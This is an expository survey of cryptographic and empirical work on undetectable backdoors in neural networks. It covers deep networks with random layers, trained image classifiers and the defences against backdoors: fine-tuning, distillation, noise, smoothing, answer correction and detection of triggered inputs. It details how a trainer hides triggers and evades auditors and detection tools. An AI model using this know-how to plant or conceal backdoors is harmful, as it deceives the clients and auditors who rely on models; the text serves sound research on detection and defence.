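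## Hiding backdoors in deep networks without obfuscation

The backdoor in random Fourier features needs no obfuscation, but it works only in networks with one hidden layer. Kalavasis and colleagues covered networks of any depth, but only obfuscated ones, and left open whether a tool weaker than iO would be enough. Three papers from 2026 give partial answers. Bogdanov and colleagues prove statistical undetectability for a restricted class of deep networks and an unusual kind of backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues plant backdoors in trained image classifiers and prove them undetectable relative to a baseline they constructed. Eggen and colleagues also work with trained classifiers and add no noise, but they do not prove that their backdoors are undetectable.

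### Networks with a random first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues (ICML 2026) start with a network whose first layer is an $m\times n$ table $A$ of independent standard normal numbers, with $m$ much smaller than $n$. This layer compresses $n$ input numbers into $m$ and stays fixed during training. Such random compression is common because it roughly preserves the distances between inputs. The rest of the network, $g$, can have many layers and be trained in any way, provided that it neither stretches nor shrinks distances too much. The whole network computes $F(x)=g(Ax)$, where the entries of $x$ must be whole numbers in a bounded range, such as pixel values.

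The condition on $g$ excludes many ordinary networks. A standard ReLU violates it by sending all negative numbers to 0, so the paper uses a "leaky" ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. The later layers also can't have fewer outputs than inputs, because they would then map some distant points to the same output. A ten-class image classifier usually ends in a layer with fewer outputs than inputs, and so would the bank's loan classifier. The theorem therefore applies mainly to networks that produce embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that another program uses to compare or classify inputs.

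The backdoor key is a list $z$ of $n$ random signs (±1). The dishonest trainer draws $A$ so that $Az$ is nearly zero. Since $A(x+z)=Ax+Az$, the inputs $x$ and $x+z$ give nearly the same output for every $x$. The key holder can also add a multiple such as $50z$, which visibly alters an image.

With this backdoor, a large change to the input leaves the output almost unchanged, whereas with the others a tiny change flips it. For example, a program that compares two photographs by their embeddings would miss a change of $50z$. But the key would not help the bank's trainer turn a denial into an approval.

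### Total variation distance

Let $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ be the probability densities of honest and backdoored tables. Their total variation distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\int|\rho_1(A)-\rho_0(A)|\,dA.$$

This distance equals the largest advantage that any test can achieve. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the distance for their backdoor is at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Both trainers then process the table in the same way, so the finished networks are no easier to tell apart than the tables.

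The trainer chooses $z$ first and then draws each row $a_i$ from the normal distribution, subject to $|\langle a_i,z\rangle|\le\kappa\sqrt n$ for a small number $\kappa$. In a table without the backdoor, this inner product has standard deviation $\sqrt n$, so anyone who knows $z$ can recognise the tampering immediately. An auditor who doesn't know $z$ has $2^n$ possible lists of signs to consider.

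Let $N(A)$ be the number of sign lists that satisfy the condition for every row of $A$. The trainer is more likely to produce a table with many such lists, because each of them is another way to arrive at the same table. The density of backdoored tables is in fact exactly $\rho_0(A)\,N(A)/\mathbb E[N]$, where the average is over honest tables. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}=\frac12\,\mathbb E\left|\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb E[N]}-1\right|\le\frac12\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E[N^2]}{\mathbb E[N]^2}-1}.$$

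If every honest table had the same number $N$ of suitable sign lists, the two distributions would be identical. The proof therefore has to show that $N$ varies little between honest tables.

If $\varphi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within $\kappa$ of zero, then $\mathbb E[N]=2^n\varphi^m$, which is at least 1 only if $\varphi\ge2^{-n/m}$. If $\kappa$ is much smaller than this requires, most honest tables have no suitable list, and an auditor with unlimited time could recognise a backdoored table by trying every list. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, $N$ varies little even if $\kappa$ is only slightly above the limit. The remaining variation comes mainly from pairs of sign lists that are almost perpendicular, since there are very many such pairs, though each has only a weak effect.

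This half of the proof uses no cryptographic assumption.

### Why outsiders cannot find such pairs

Suppose an outsider finds two different inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with nearly equal outputs. Since $g$ doesn't shrink distances much, $Ax_1$ and $Ax_2$ must be close too. The difference $x_1-x_2$ is a list of small whole numbers, not all zero, that $A$ sends close to zero. The restriction to small whole numbers makes finding such a list hard. If the inputs could be any real numbers, the outsider could quickly find an exact solution with linear algebra, because $A$ has more columns than rows.

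With a single row, this is the number balancing problem, which asks for a choice of signs that makes $n$ random numbers nearly cancel. For example, $1.31-0.47-0.92+0.11=0.03$. With 100 numbers, the best choice of signs typically brings the sum to around $10^{-29}$, but there are $2^{100}$ choices. The best efficient method that Bogdanov and colleagues cite dates from 1982 and reaches sums of about $2^{-c(\log n)^2}$ for some constant $c$, although sums near $2^{-n}$ exist. Earlier work showed that efficiently reaching $2^{-(\log n)^{3+\varepsilon}}$ would make it possible to solve worst-case lattice problems faster than cryptographers believe possible. A similar result covers tables with many rows. The trainer avoids the search by choosing $z$ before drawing $A$, much as someone who picks two primes and multiplies them never has to factor the product.

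These hardness results apply to honest tables, but the outsider has a backdoored one. A small total variation distance between the two distributions is not enough to extend the results, because at a distance of 0.03, an outsider might find pairs in 3 percent of backdoored tables and never in honest ones. The proof therefore also uses a stricter measure, the Rényi divergence $D=\ln(\mathbb E[N^2]/\mathbb E[N]^2)$. An outsider who succeeds on backdoored tables with probability $p$ must succeed on honest ones with probability at least $p^2/e^{D}$. Since the hardness results make success on honest tables negligible and $D$ is close to zero, $p$ must also be negligible.

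A single backdoored input reveals the key to anyone who also has the original, because the two differ by $z$ or a multiple of it. The trainer can prove ownership by publishing $z$ and letting anyone check that the network gives nearly equal outputs for $0$ and $z$. Once $z$ is public, though, anyone could repeat the demonstration. To make the proof reusable, Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that someone knows a secret without revealing it.

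### Strength at practical sizes

The guaranteed strength, which measures how much closer the key holder can bring two outputs than an outsider can, grows roughly like $2^{n/m}/\sqrt{nm}$. Distortion in the later layers reduces it, and each layer of leaky ReLUs with a factor of 0.01 can cost a factor of 100. With $n=10{,}000$, $m=100$ and ten such layers that are otherwise free of distortion, this leaves

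$$\frac{2^{100}}{100^{10}\cdot1000}\approx10^7,$$

apart from smaller factors that the theorem doesn't specify.

The paper's demonstration compresses its inputs much less. It uses Fashion-MNIST, which contains 28 by 28 pixel images of clothing, so $n=784$, and a first layer with $m=256$. A linear classifier on the embeddings was about 89 percent accurate, compared with at most 84 percent for purely linear models. Bogdanov and colleagues report that, depending on the parameters, the key can bring two embeddings orders of magnitude closer together than those of other images in the same class.

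At these sizes, the statistical guarantee can't cover such close pairs. It needs $\varphi$ to be at least about $2^{-784/256}\approx0.12$, so $\kappa$ must be about 0.15 or more. Adding $z$ then typically shifts each first-layer output by about 2.4. Changing a single pixel by one grey level shifts each output by only about 1, so an outsider without the key does better. Even then, an auditor who adds up the squares of the weights has an advantage of about 0.16.

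A separate experiment tested whether outsiders could match a planted key. For tables with 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the key brought the length of $Az$ down to a few times $10^{-10}$, while the best of three other search methods got no lower than 0.03. But the chance that an honest table with 10 rows contains such a good sign list is less than 1 in $10^{78}$, so these backdoors are not statistically undetectable. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge this. They think it plausible, but do not prove, that the backdoors are still computationally undetectable, meaning that efficient auditors can't recognise them.

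### A sparse secret in a trained classifier

Choudhary and colleagues start with a trained image classifier. An encoder turns each image into a list of features, and one or more fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each class. The attack leaves the encoder unchanged and alters weights in the later layers. It uses a secret direction $s$ in feature space and a trigger, which is a fixed pattern of pixel changes that moves any image's features along $s$. The altered weights turn this movement into a higher score for a target class. The features of ordinary images should have only a small component along $s$, so their scores should hardly change.

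The attack adds $\eta_j+\xi_js$ to the $j$-th altered column of weights, where $\eta_j$ is normal noise with variance $\tau^2$ in every direction and $\xi_j$ is a random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The honest baseline adds only $\eta_j$. After an auditor subtracts the original weights and divides by $\tau$, the baseline's columns are standard normal, while the backdoored columns have variance $1+\theta$ along $s$, where $\theta=\sigma^2/\tau^2$.

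Telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem, and the 2022 backdoor for rectified linear units also relies on it. Anyone with a sparse PCA sample of unknown type could add it to a trained classifier's weights and use an auditor who can detect the backdoor to identify the sample's type. The proof therefore holds even against an auditor who has the original weights. The proof requires $\theta$ to be small compared with $k\sqrt{(\log d)/t}$, where $d$ is the number of features, $k$ the number of nonzero entries in $s$, and $t$ the number of altered columns.

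The experiments used a small convolutional network (ConvNet), ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) and 43 classes of traffic signs (GTSRB). The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, noise only | Accuracy, backdoored | Trigger success, noise only | Trigger success, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ConvNet | 80.0% | 74.1% | 0.3% | 99.5% |
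| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT | 97.5% | 97.3% | 18.8% | 99.6% |
| SVHN | ConvNet | 90.9% | 85.2% | 29.0% | 75.5% |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 0.9% | 80.4% |
| SVHN | ViT | 96.9% | 95.5% | 0.4% | 95.5% |
| GTSRB | ConvNet | 88.6% | 80.8% | 12.4% | 75.0% |
| GTSRB | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 2.8% | 60.8% |
| GTSRB | ViT | 98.0% | 97.6% | 1.2% | 70.8% |

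The trigger rarely works without the altered weights, so the trigger alone doesn't explain the backdoor's success. The backdoor's success rate on traffic signs varied widely, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points.

The three detectors all try to reconstruct a trigger from the finished model. Their average advantages were 0.14 for Neural Cleanse, 0.01 for FeatureRE and 0.21 for UNICORN. Each setting had only ten backdoored and ten clean models, so a detector that guessed at random would show an average advantage of about 0.18. In eight of the nine settings, FeatureRE flagged either every model or none. UNICORN's most promising result was on the transformers trained on traffic signs, where it flagged five of the ten backdoored models and none of the clean ones.

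Measuring accuracy reveals the backdoor better than any of these detectors. The noise alone lowers accuracy by at most 0.24 percentage points, while the full attack lowers it by 6 to 9 points on the two smaller architectures. An undetectable backdoor would not produce such a gap, so the guarantee does not hold at the sizes tested.

The likely reason is that $\theta$ was far too large. For ResNet-18, with $d=512$, $k=22$ and $t=10$, $\theta$ should be much smaller than about 17, but it was between roughly 9,200 and 25,600. At the lower figure, the planted part of a column typically has length about $96\tau$, while the noise has length about $23\tau$. An auditor who had the original weights would see the difference at once. Choudhary and colleagues found that $\theta/k$ did not rise systematically with $d$, which they call compatible with the theorem, since the theorem only describes what happens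 as networks grow without limit.

The experiments also depart from the proof because $s$ comes from the optimised trigger instead of being a random sparse direction. An auditor has the same encoder and could repeat the optimisation. Choudhary and colleagues reply that different starting points lead to different directions, but they don't measure how easily an outsider could find a trigger that works as well.

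### A direction the network already has

Eggen and colleagues avoid adding noise by using directions that training creates. A network that can tell ships from trucks must represent them differently, so some direction in its internal representation leads from ships to trucks. They estimate this direction from sample images of the two classes, keep its largest entries, and strengthen the network's response along it. They optimise a trigger that pushes the representations of ship images in that direction. The delivered network has the usual architecture and differs from its clean counterpart only in the output layer.

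They tested ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and on medical images of blood cells, skin lesions and tissue, using two pairs of classes for each network and dataset. Across the 16 settings, the trigger moved an average of 93 percent of images into the target class in the backdoored networks, compared with 53 percent in the clean networks. Altering the weights helped much more in some settings than in others. The transformer's rate rose from 0 to 89 percent for one pair of blood cell types, but only from 96 to 100 percent for one pair of tissue classes.

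The transformers lost at most 3 percentage points of accuracy. ResNet-18 lost almost nothing on blood cells, but 3 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 to 9 on tissue. The trainer can reduce this drop by using a weaker spike. In tests with ResNet-18 on blood cells, the backdoor worked 88 percent of the time with a spike of strength 0.025, and accuracy did not visibly fall. With a spike of strength 1, it worked 100 percent of the time, but accuracy fell from 98 to 81 percent.

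Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class in any of the 16 settings. A second detector, SmoothInv, found triggers for the target class but also for many other classes, so it couldn't identify the target. Both detectors look for triggers and don't test whether the weights respond unusually strongly along some direction.

Eggen and colleagues conjecture that such a test would also fail, even if the auditor knew the strength of the change and could estimate its direction. In a square table of pure noise, chance can make the measured variance in some direction almost four times the true value. Trained weights often exceed that limit because training strengthens useful directions, so a strong direction is not necessarily a sign of tampering.

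An outsider with the weights and some sample images can estimate the same direction and optimise their own trigger, so the key gives its holder little advantage. The altered weights therefore probably make the network easier to fool for anyone who can read them.

### Undetectable compared with what?

Eggen and colleagues point out that a proof for trained networks would probably need a mathematical description of how their weights are distributed, which nobody has. But a client can look for the backdoor without that description, because anyone who can run the agreed training procedure can produce honest models.

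A client with enough computing power could therefore train a hundred clean models for comparison. CIFAR-10 has only 90 ordered pairs of classes, so the client could measure how strongly each model responds along the direction for each pair and check whether the delivered model stands out. Eggen and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the client can't train clean models. This assumption is realistic for many clients, but it makes their conjecture depend on the client's budget and data, whereas the 2022 definition covers every efficient auditor.

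A client who gets a model from a public repository may not know the training procedure, and so can't produce honest models for comparison. Choudhary and colleagues avoid this problem with their noisy baseline. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid it by leaving the first layer untrained, so its honest distribution is known exactly.

Work from October 2026 extends the question from hidden triggers to concealed capabilities, which a model has but does not show when tested.

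### The constructions side by side

The table covers the main constructions since 2022. "Full model" means that the auditor has all the weights.

| Construction | Auditor's access | Assumption | Networks | Non-replicable | Tried in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Queries only | One-way functions | Any classifier | Yes | A variant, by Ngo and colleagues |
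| Random Fourier features (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Full model and claimed random draws | Worst-case lattice problems | One hidden layer of random features | No | At small sizes, by Collins and colleagues |
| Random rectified linear units (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Full model | Sparse PCA | One hidden layer of random features | No | No |
| Signature check under obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Full model | iO and one-way functions | Any network, after obfuscation | Yes | No |
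| Obfuscated language model (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Full model | iO and one-way functions | Language models, after obfuscation | No | No |
| Near-equal outputs (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Full model and unlimited time | None for hiding; lattice problems for the key's value | Deep, with a random first layer and no later compression | No | Small demonstration |
| Sparse secret plus noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Full model | Sparse PCA | Trained classifiers with fully connected final layers | No | Yes, outside the range the proof covers |
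| Strengthened class direction (Eggen and colleagues) | Full model, but no clean models | Unproved conjecture | Trained image classifiers | No | Yes |

The 2026 papers show that a trainer can hide a backdoor without iO if the network has a random layer or if the client accepts added noise. None of their backdoors is non-replicable. The obfuscated signature check is still the only construction in the table whose backdoor is both non-replicable and hidden from someone who reads the weights.

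## Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A client who cannot detect a backdoor can still try to disable it. In 2024, Goldwasser and colleagues compared this to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the comparison to Or Zamir, a co-author of the 2022 paper. The client can change the network, change each input, or correct the network's answers. Each method has to be judged against a trainer who prepares for it.

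### Further training

The bank might continue to train the delivered classifier on its own data, hoping to disrupt a backdoor with far less work than full training takes. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly changes each weight $w$ by the rule

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w},$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures the network's errors on the training data and $\eta$ is a small step size. A weight whose slope $\partial\ell/\partial w$ is zero does not move.

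Training on ordinary inputs adjusts the honest classifier but can leave the backdoor's signature verifier unchanged. Suppose the verifier makes 100 separate checks, $c$ of them succeed, and its last neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(c-99.5)$. A valid signature passes every check, so the neuron outputs 0.5. An ordinary loan application passes perhaps half of them, so the neuron receives about −49.5 and outputs 0. A slight change to a weight in the verifier might turn −49.5 into −49.4, but the output and the loss would stay the same, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is zero. The slope is also zero for the weight applied to the neuron's output, because that weight multiplies 0.

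In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues noted that most natural versions of their signature backdoor are persistent, because the bank would need a training example with a valid signature to change the verifier's weights, and it cannot forge one. The bank could still acquire such an example by accident if a customer used the backdoor, defaulted on the loan, and ended up in its records with the correct label.

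### Three copies and a majority vote

The 2022 paper also contains a more general theorem. For every network $N$ of depth $d$, there is a network $N'$ that computes the same function, has depth $d+1$ and roughly three times the size, and does not change under gradient descent. It consists of three copies of $N$ side by side, whose outputs $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ go to a final perceptron. The perceptron outputs 1 if

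$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ge\tfrac32,$$

which is a majority vote.

The proof changes one weight at a time. A weight inside one copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two copies outvote it. In the final perceptron, the three votes agree as long as the copies are intact, so the threshold could lie anywhere between 0 and 3, or any one of the three coefficients could fall from 1 almost to −1/2, without changing the result. A small change to any single weight therefore leaves the output the same, so every slope is zero.

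The theorem is weaker than it sounds because its proof uses perceptrons. A small change to a weight almost never changes a perceptron's output, so nearly all slopes in a perceptron network are zero even without the copies. The copies matter only for inputs that lie exactly on a threshold. Practical networks use smoother neurons so that gradient descent can train them. If a trainer combined three smooth copies by returning the median of their scores, changing one weight would still not affect the median. But changing the same weight in all three copies would, and common training software passes a slope to at least one of the tied copies, so the weights would start to change.

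A network that never changes is also suspicious. After one training step, the bank would notice that no weight had changed and that the network could not learn from new data. A careful trainer would therefore protect only the verifier and leave the classifier trainable.

Although Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for every loss, the proof covers only losses that depend on the network's outputs. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whatever the data. This can break an AND gate with two weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. If each step multiplies the weights by $1-10^{-5}$ and leaves the threshold unchanged, the weights fall below 0.75 after about 29,000 steps, and the gate stops working. A trainer who expects weight decay can build gates with more tolerance, but a zero slope alone does not guarantee that the backdoor persists.

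### Pruning, distillation and noisy weights

Pruning deletes parts of a network that seem to contribute little. One common version removes neurons that stay inactive on the client's data. The verifier's last neuron is an ideal candidate because it is inactive on ordinary inputs, which also protects it from gradient descent. The trainer can respond by splitting the verdict between two active neurons, one that carries some ordinary signal $b$ and another that carries $b$ plus the verdict. Both vary on ordinary inputs, and only their difference triggers the backdoor. The client could then look for neurons that always agree, and the trainer could disguise the verdict further.

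Distillation is much harder to evade. The client trains a new network to imitate the delivered one's answers on ordinary inputs, then discards the delivered one. The proof that queries do not reveal a signature backdoor also shows that distillation removes it, because every answer the client sees is the same as the honest model's, except with negligible probability. The new network is therefore what the client would have obtained by distilling the honest model. This holds even if the trainer obfuscated the delivered network.

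However, distillation requires a supply of realistic inputs and enough computing power to train a network, which the client may have lacked in the first place. It also copies ordinary mistakes, including any wrong labels that the trainer planted on common inputs.

What about backdoors in random features, which an auditor cannot detect even with all the weights? Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these can survive gradient descent. They are easy to disrupt with noise, however. In the earlier example, the key $\omega$ has length 20 and the trainer makes every $\langle g_i,\omega\rangle$ almost a half-integer. Suppose the client adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.025 to every first-layer weight and then refits the output layer. The noise shifts each inner product by a random amount with standard deviation $0.025\times20=0.5$. On average, the reversal of the score shrinks by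 a factor of

$$e^{-2\pi^2\times0.5^2}\approx0.007.$$

The noise barely changes the distribution of the weights, whose variance rises from 1 to 1.0006, so the client still has an ordinary random-features network. Adding the key to an input then affects the output no more than any other change of the same length.

The same method weakens the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, which makes distinct inputs give nearly equal outputs. With 10,000 input coordinates and noise of 0.01 per weight, each first-layer output changes by about 1 when the key holder adds $z$. An outsider can get an equally small change without the key by changing a single coordinate by 1. A trainer could use a shorter key in the random-features construction, which would force the client to add more noise, but a shorter key requires stronger hardness assumptions. These constructions make backdoors undetectable but not persistent.

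### Breaking the trigger

Changing the inputs takes less work than changing the network. In the photograph example, a single wrong bit invalidates the signature, so the client can disable the backdoor by flipping one randomly chosen last bit in each image before classifying it. An honestly trained classifier should not be sensitive to such a small change.

The trainer can respond by protecting the signature with an error-correcting code, which Goldwasser and colleagues mention as a slight modification of their construction. The signature must then cover only the parts of the input that the noise leaves alone, such as the first seven bits of each colour value. The signature and target bit take up 513 bits before encoding, and all 3,072 last bits are free to hold the encoded version.

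The simplest code stores each bit five times and takes a majority vote. If the client flips each last bit with probability 10 percent, the vote gets about 0.86 percent of the bits wrong. That is four or five errors among 513 bits, and even one is too many. Better codes use the space more efficiently and could in principle tolerate flips in about a quarter of the last bits.

The client can then replace all the last bits with random ones, and no error-correcting code can recover a signature stored there. The trainer has to move the signature to higher bits, and moving it up by one bit doubles the change to the picture. The client also has the advantage of choosing the noise after delivery and keeping the choice secret, whereas the trainer must fix the code in advance. But the trainer can estimate how much noise the client will tolerate before the classifier becomes inaccurate, and design the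 code to withstand that much.

### What smoothing guarantees

Smoothing replaces guesses about the trigger with a theorem. If $h$ is the delivered network, with scores between −1 and 1, the smoothed network returns the average score over noisy copies of the input:

$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb E\,[h(x+t)],$$

where every coordinate of $t$ is independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Goldwasser and colleagues give two bounds. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$,

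$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

The second bound concerns accuracy. Let $f^*$ be the correct function, and suppose that its value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and that the inputs are uniformly distributed over some region. Smoothing then raises the average error by at most

$$2L\sigma\sqrt d,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates.

The first bound requires no trust in the trainer. When $x$ and $y$ are close compared with $\sigma$, the distributions of sample points around them overlap almost completely, so the averages of $h$ over them can differ only slightly, whatever $h$ is. (The published proof drops a cross term, but measuring the overlap directly gives a stronger bound, with a constant of about 0.80 instead of $e\sqrt2\approx3.84$.) The second bound needs assumptions about the real task, but not about the network, and the client can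 measure the smoothed network's accuracy directly. Estimating a smoothed score to within 0.1 with 99 percent confidence takes about 1,060 evaluations of the network.

For photographs, the numbers are discouraging. The signature and target bit in a 32 by 32 image change it by a distance of at most about 0.09. To keep the resulting change in the score below 1/4, the theorem requires

$$\sigma\ge\frac{3.84\times0.09}{0.25}\approx1.4,$$

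although pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Even the sharper constant gives 0.29, about the standard deviation of a completely random pixel.

At that noise level, the accuracy bound is useless too. Two images can be at most $\sqrt d$ apart, so a correct function that takes both the values −1 and 1 must have $L\ge2/\sqrt d$. The bound then allows an added error of $4\sigma$, which is 5.6 for $\sigma=1.4$ and about 1.15 for $\sigma=0.29$. Both are larger than 1, the maximum error of a network that always answers 0. The parameter example in the 2022 paper has a similar problem, because it sets $L$ to at most $d^{-3/4}$. With 10,000 input coordinates, each ±1, the correct score could vary by no more than 0.2 over the whole input space.

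Much weaker noise disables the uncoded signature. With $\sigma=0.01$, practically none of the sample points contains a valid signature, so the backdoor has no effect on the average. The first bound is too loose to show this, because at this noise level it allows a change of about 35, while scores can differ by at most 2. It has to hold for every network and every change of length 0.09, including networks with a backdoor that responds to a whole region of inputs. The weak noise works here only because very small changes to the input break this trigger.

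A trainer who knows $\sigma$ can evade smoothing by making larger changes to the inputs. The random-features backdoor evades it with a key that reverses the network's answer at almost every point, and so also reverses the average of the answers around $x$. The smoothed scores of $x$ and $x+\omega$ are nearly opposite, however large $\sigma$ is. The theorem still holds, but only because strong noise pushes both scores towards zero, and by then the classifier is no longer useful.

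Smoothing also fails if the trainer has corrupted all the answers near an input, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' 2024 tax example. Their own method uses the model's answers at random inputs far from that input.

### Correcting answers with random questions

The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program $P$ adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15 percent of inputs. To compute $27+58$ without knowing which inputs fail, we choose a random number $u$, such as 64, and use $P$ to compute $27+64$ and $58-64$, which should give 91 and 94. We then use $P$ to compute $91+94$, which should give 85. All three answers are correct with a probability of at least 55 percent, so repeating the procedure with new random values of $u$ and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely.

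This example relies on the errors being random. A malicious programmer could corrupt every sum that starts with 27, and the first question would always get a wrong answer. A defence against a dishonest trainer therefore needs questions that each look like an ordinary random input, whatever input the trainer has targeted.

Goldwasser and colleagues define success by comparing the defender's output with an ideal distribution of clean models, which depends only on the real task. The defender can query the delivered model $\tilde f$ and may also use some correctly labelled examples. Whenever $\tilde f$ is accurate enough, the defender must produce an accurate model whose distribution is almost exactly the ideal one. The trainer's choice of a sufficiently accurate $\tilde f$ therefore has practically no effect on the result.

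The client can check the accuracy requirement on a random sample, but must assume that the correct labels follow a certain kind of pattern. The trainer has no control over that pattern. The defence must also use fewer resources than training a new model, or it would be pointless.

In one construction, the defender builds an entire clean model. The inputs are lists of $n$ signs, 1 or −1, all equally likely. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the signs. For example, the majority of three signs is

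$$\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3).$$

The construction assumes that the correct labels nearly match a function whose nonzero weights are all at least $\tau$ in size. Here $\tau=1/2$.

The defender uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which queries $\tilde f$ to find all the parities with large weights. If the average squared errors of $\tilde f$ and of the ideal function are at most $(\tau/6)^2$, no weight in $\tilde f$ differs from the ideal one by more than $\tau/3$. Parities that belong in the function then have weights of at least $2\tau/3$, and all others at most $\tau/3$. Every sufficiently accurate model therefore yields the same list of parities. The defender estimates their weights from fresh examples, without using $\tilde f$ again.

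This can save a lot of computation. No known method can learn functions that depend on only about $\log n$ of the inputs from random examples in polynomial time, but the defence can run in polynomial time on them. However, it needs an extremely accurate model, which is impossible for something as unpredictable as loan repayment. With yes-or-no labels, the model's error rate may be at most $(\tau/12)^2$, or 0.17 percent for the majority of three. For decision trees of depth 6 on 64 inputs, $\tau$ is 1/32 and the limit is about 7 errors per million.

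### Straight lines and polynomials

Goldwasser and colleagues also give more efficient methods that fix one answer at a time, for tasks where the correct score is nearly a linear function of the inputs. To find the score at $x^*$, the defender picks two random points on a line through $x^*$, gets the model's score at each, and extends the straight line through the two scores to $x^*$. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of occasional bad answers.

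The points are difficult to choose because each one, taken alone, must be uniformly distributed over all the inputs, so that the trainer cannot corrupt it more often than any other input. Choosing the second point uniformly along the line would not achieve this. In a ten-dimensional ball, for example, only 1/1,024 of the volume lies within half a radius of the centre, but half of a line from the centre to the edge does. The defender therefore has to favour distant points. When $x^*$ is the centre of an $n$-dimensional ball, the probability density along the line at distance $r$ must be proportional to $r^{n-1}$.

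In high dimensions, both points tend to be far from $x^*$ and relatively close together, so extending the line magnifies their errors. The theorem allows for a factor of $20n$, so for a loan form with 20 numbers, a final score accurate to 0.1 requires a model accurate to 0.00025 on most inputs. The trainer can still push the score up or down within that 0.1 margin. If the noise in the real labels is harmless, a second method uses correctly labelled examples to estimate and remove this bias, and errors grow by a factor of about $n^{0.9}$ instead of $n$.

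For polynomials of degree $d$, the defender queries $d+1$ points on a line and fits a curve through them. Errors can grow by a factor of about $(nd^2)^d$, up to constants. With $n = 20$ inputs and $d = 3$, that is nearly 6 million.

If the assumptions hold, even a trainer who knows about the defence cannot get around it, because the guarantee covers every model that passes the accuracy check. However, clients could often learn such simple functions themselves. Without noise, 21 suitable examples determine a linear function of 20 numbers, and 1,771 determine a cubic polynomial. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the defence cannot work for every task. If the correct labels have no pattern, asking about one input reveals nothing about the others, and correcting the model takes about as many examples as learning from scratch. Image recognition lies between these extremes, and nobody has identified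 a pattern in its labels that would support such a proof.

### When an answer is easier to fix than to question

A defender who can correct wrong answers can usually recognise them too. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) study when this is true in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*. In their setting, an attacker receives a model and submits an input designed to fool it. A detector must raise an alarm if the model's answer is wrong. A mitigator may either raise an alarm or supply a correct answer. Neither may raise many alarms on ordinary inputs.

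For classification, detection and mitigation are equivalent. A detector can serve as a mitigator by passing on the model's answer whenever it raises no alarm. Conversely, a mitigator can be used for detection by comparing its answer with the model's and raising an alarm when they differ. This second conversion works because each input has only one correct label. In tasks with many correct answers, such as writing text, two good answers will usually differ, so the comparison is useless.

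Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Each input has a difficulty level $k$, and a correct answer is another valid input of level at least $k+\lfloor\sqrt k\rfloor$. A model trained on $K$ examples can handle levels up to about $K$. The attacker feeds the model's answers back into it, and each round raises the level. For $K=10{,}000$, about 200 rounds are enough to produce an input the model cannot handle.

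The mitigator collects on the order of $\sqrt K$ fresh examples, which is enough for it to answer these slightly harder inputs. Encryption prevents a detector from telling how hard an input is, even if the detector has many more examples. The proof assumes several advanced cryptographic tools, including encryption that allows computation on encrypted data. The task is artificial, so the result does not show that mitigation is easier for real language models.

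Gluch and Goldwasser assume an honest trainer and note that it is unclear whether the equivalence for classification holds when the trainer is malicious. Even so, if the bank has a reliable way to correct its loan classifier, it can compare the corrected and original answers and flag every application on which they differ. This does not contradict the undetectability theorems, because the bank has no backdoored application to test until a customer submits one.

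### Recognising a backdoored input

Christiano and colleagues ask when a defender can recognise a backdoored input as it arrives. In their game, the defender receives either a backdoored function $f^*$ with its trigger $x^*$ or the original function $f$ with a random input, and must tell which. The attacker first chooses $f$ and the distribution of inputs. The trigger $x^*$ is then drawn at random, and the attacker chooses $f^*$ from the same known class of functions as $f$. The two functions must differ on $x^*$, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.

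The attacker must choose $f$ before seeing $x^*$. Otherwise, they could choose an $f$ with an exception at $x^*$ and an $f^*$ with an exception somewhere else. The defender would receive a function with one exception in either case and could only guess which one it was.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on the VC dimension $D$ of the class, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The best defender fails with probability proportional to $D\varepsilon$, up to one half. The defender labels random inputs with the delivered function, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times with fresh random inputs and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the delivered function. The proof gives a failure probability of at most about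 $15D\varepsilon$, which is 1.5 percent for $D=1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$.

The method works because a backdoor that affects few inputs is unlikely to appear in the random sample. It resembles distillation, except that the client keeps the delivered model and looks for inputs on which it disagrees with the distilled one. If the bank's distilled classifier agreed with the original on 97 percent of ordinary applications, staff would have to review the other 3 percent as well as any backdoored ones. A trainer could try to avoid an alarm by altering applications to fool the distilled classifier too, though a signature alone would not be enough.

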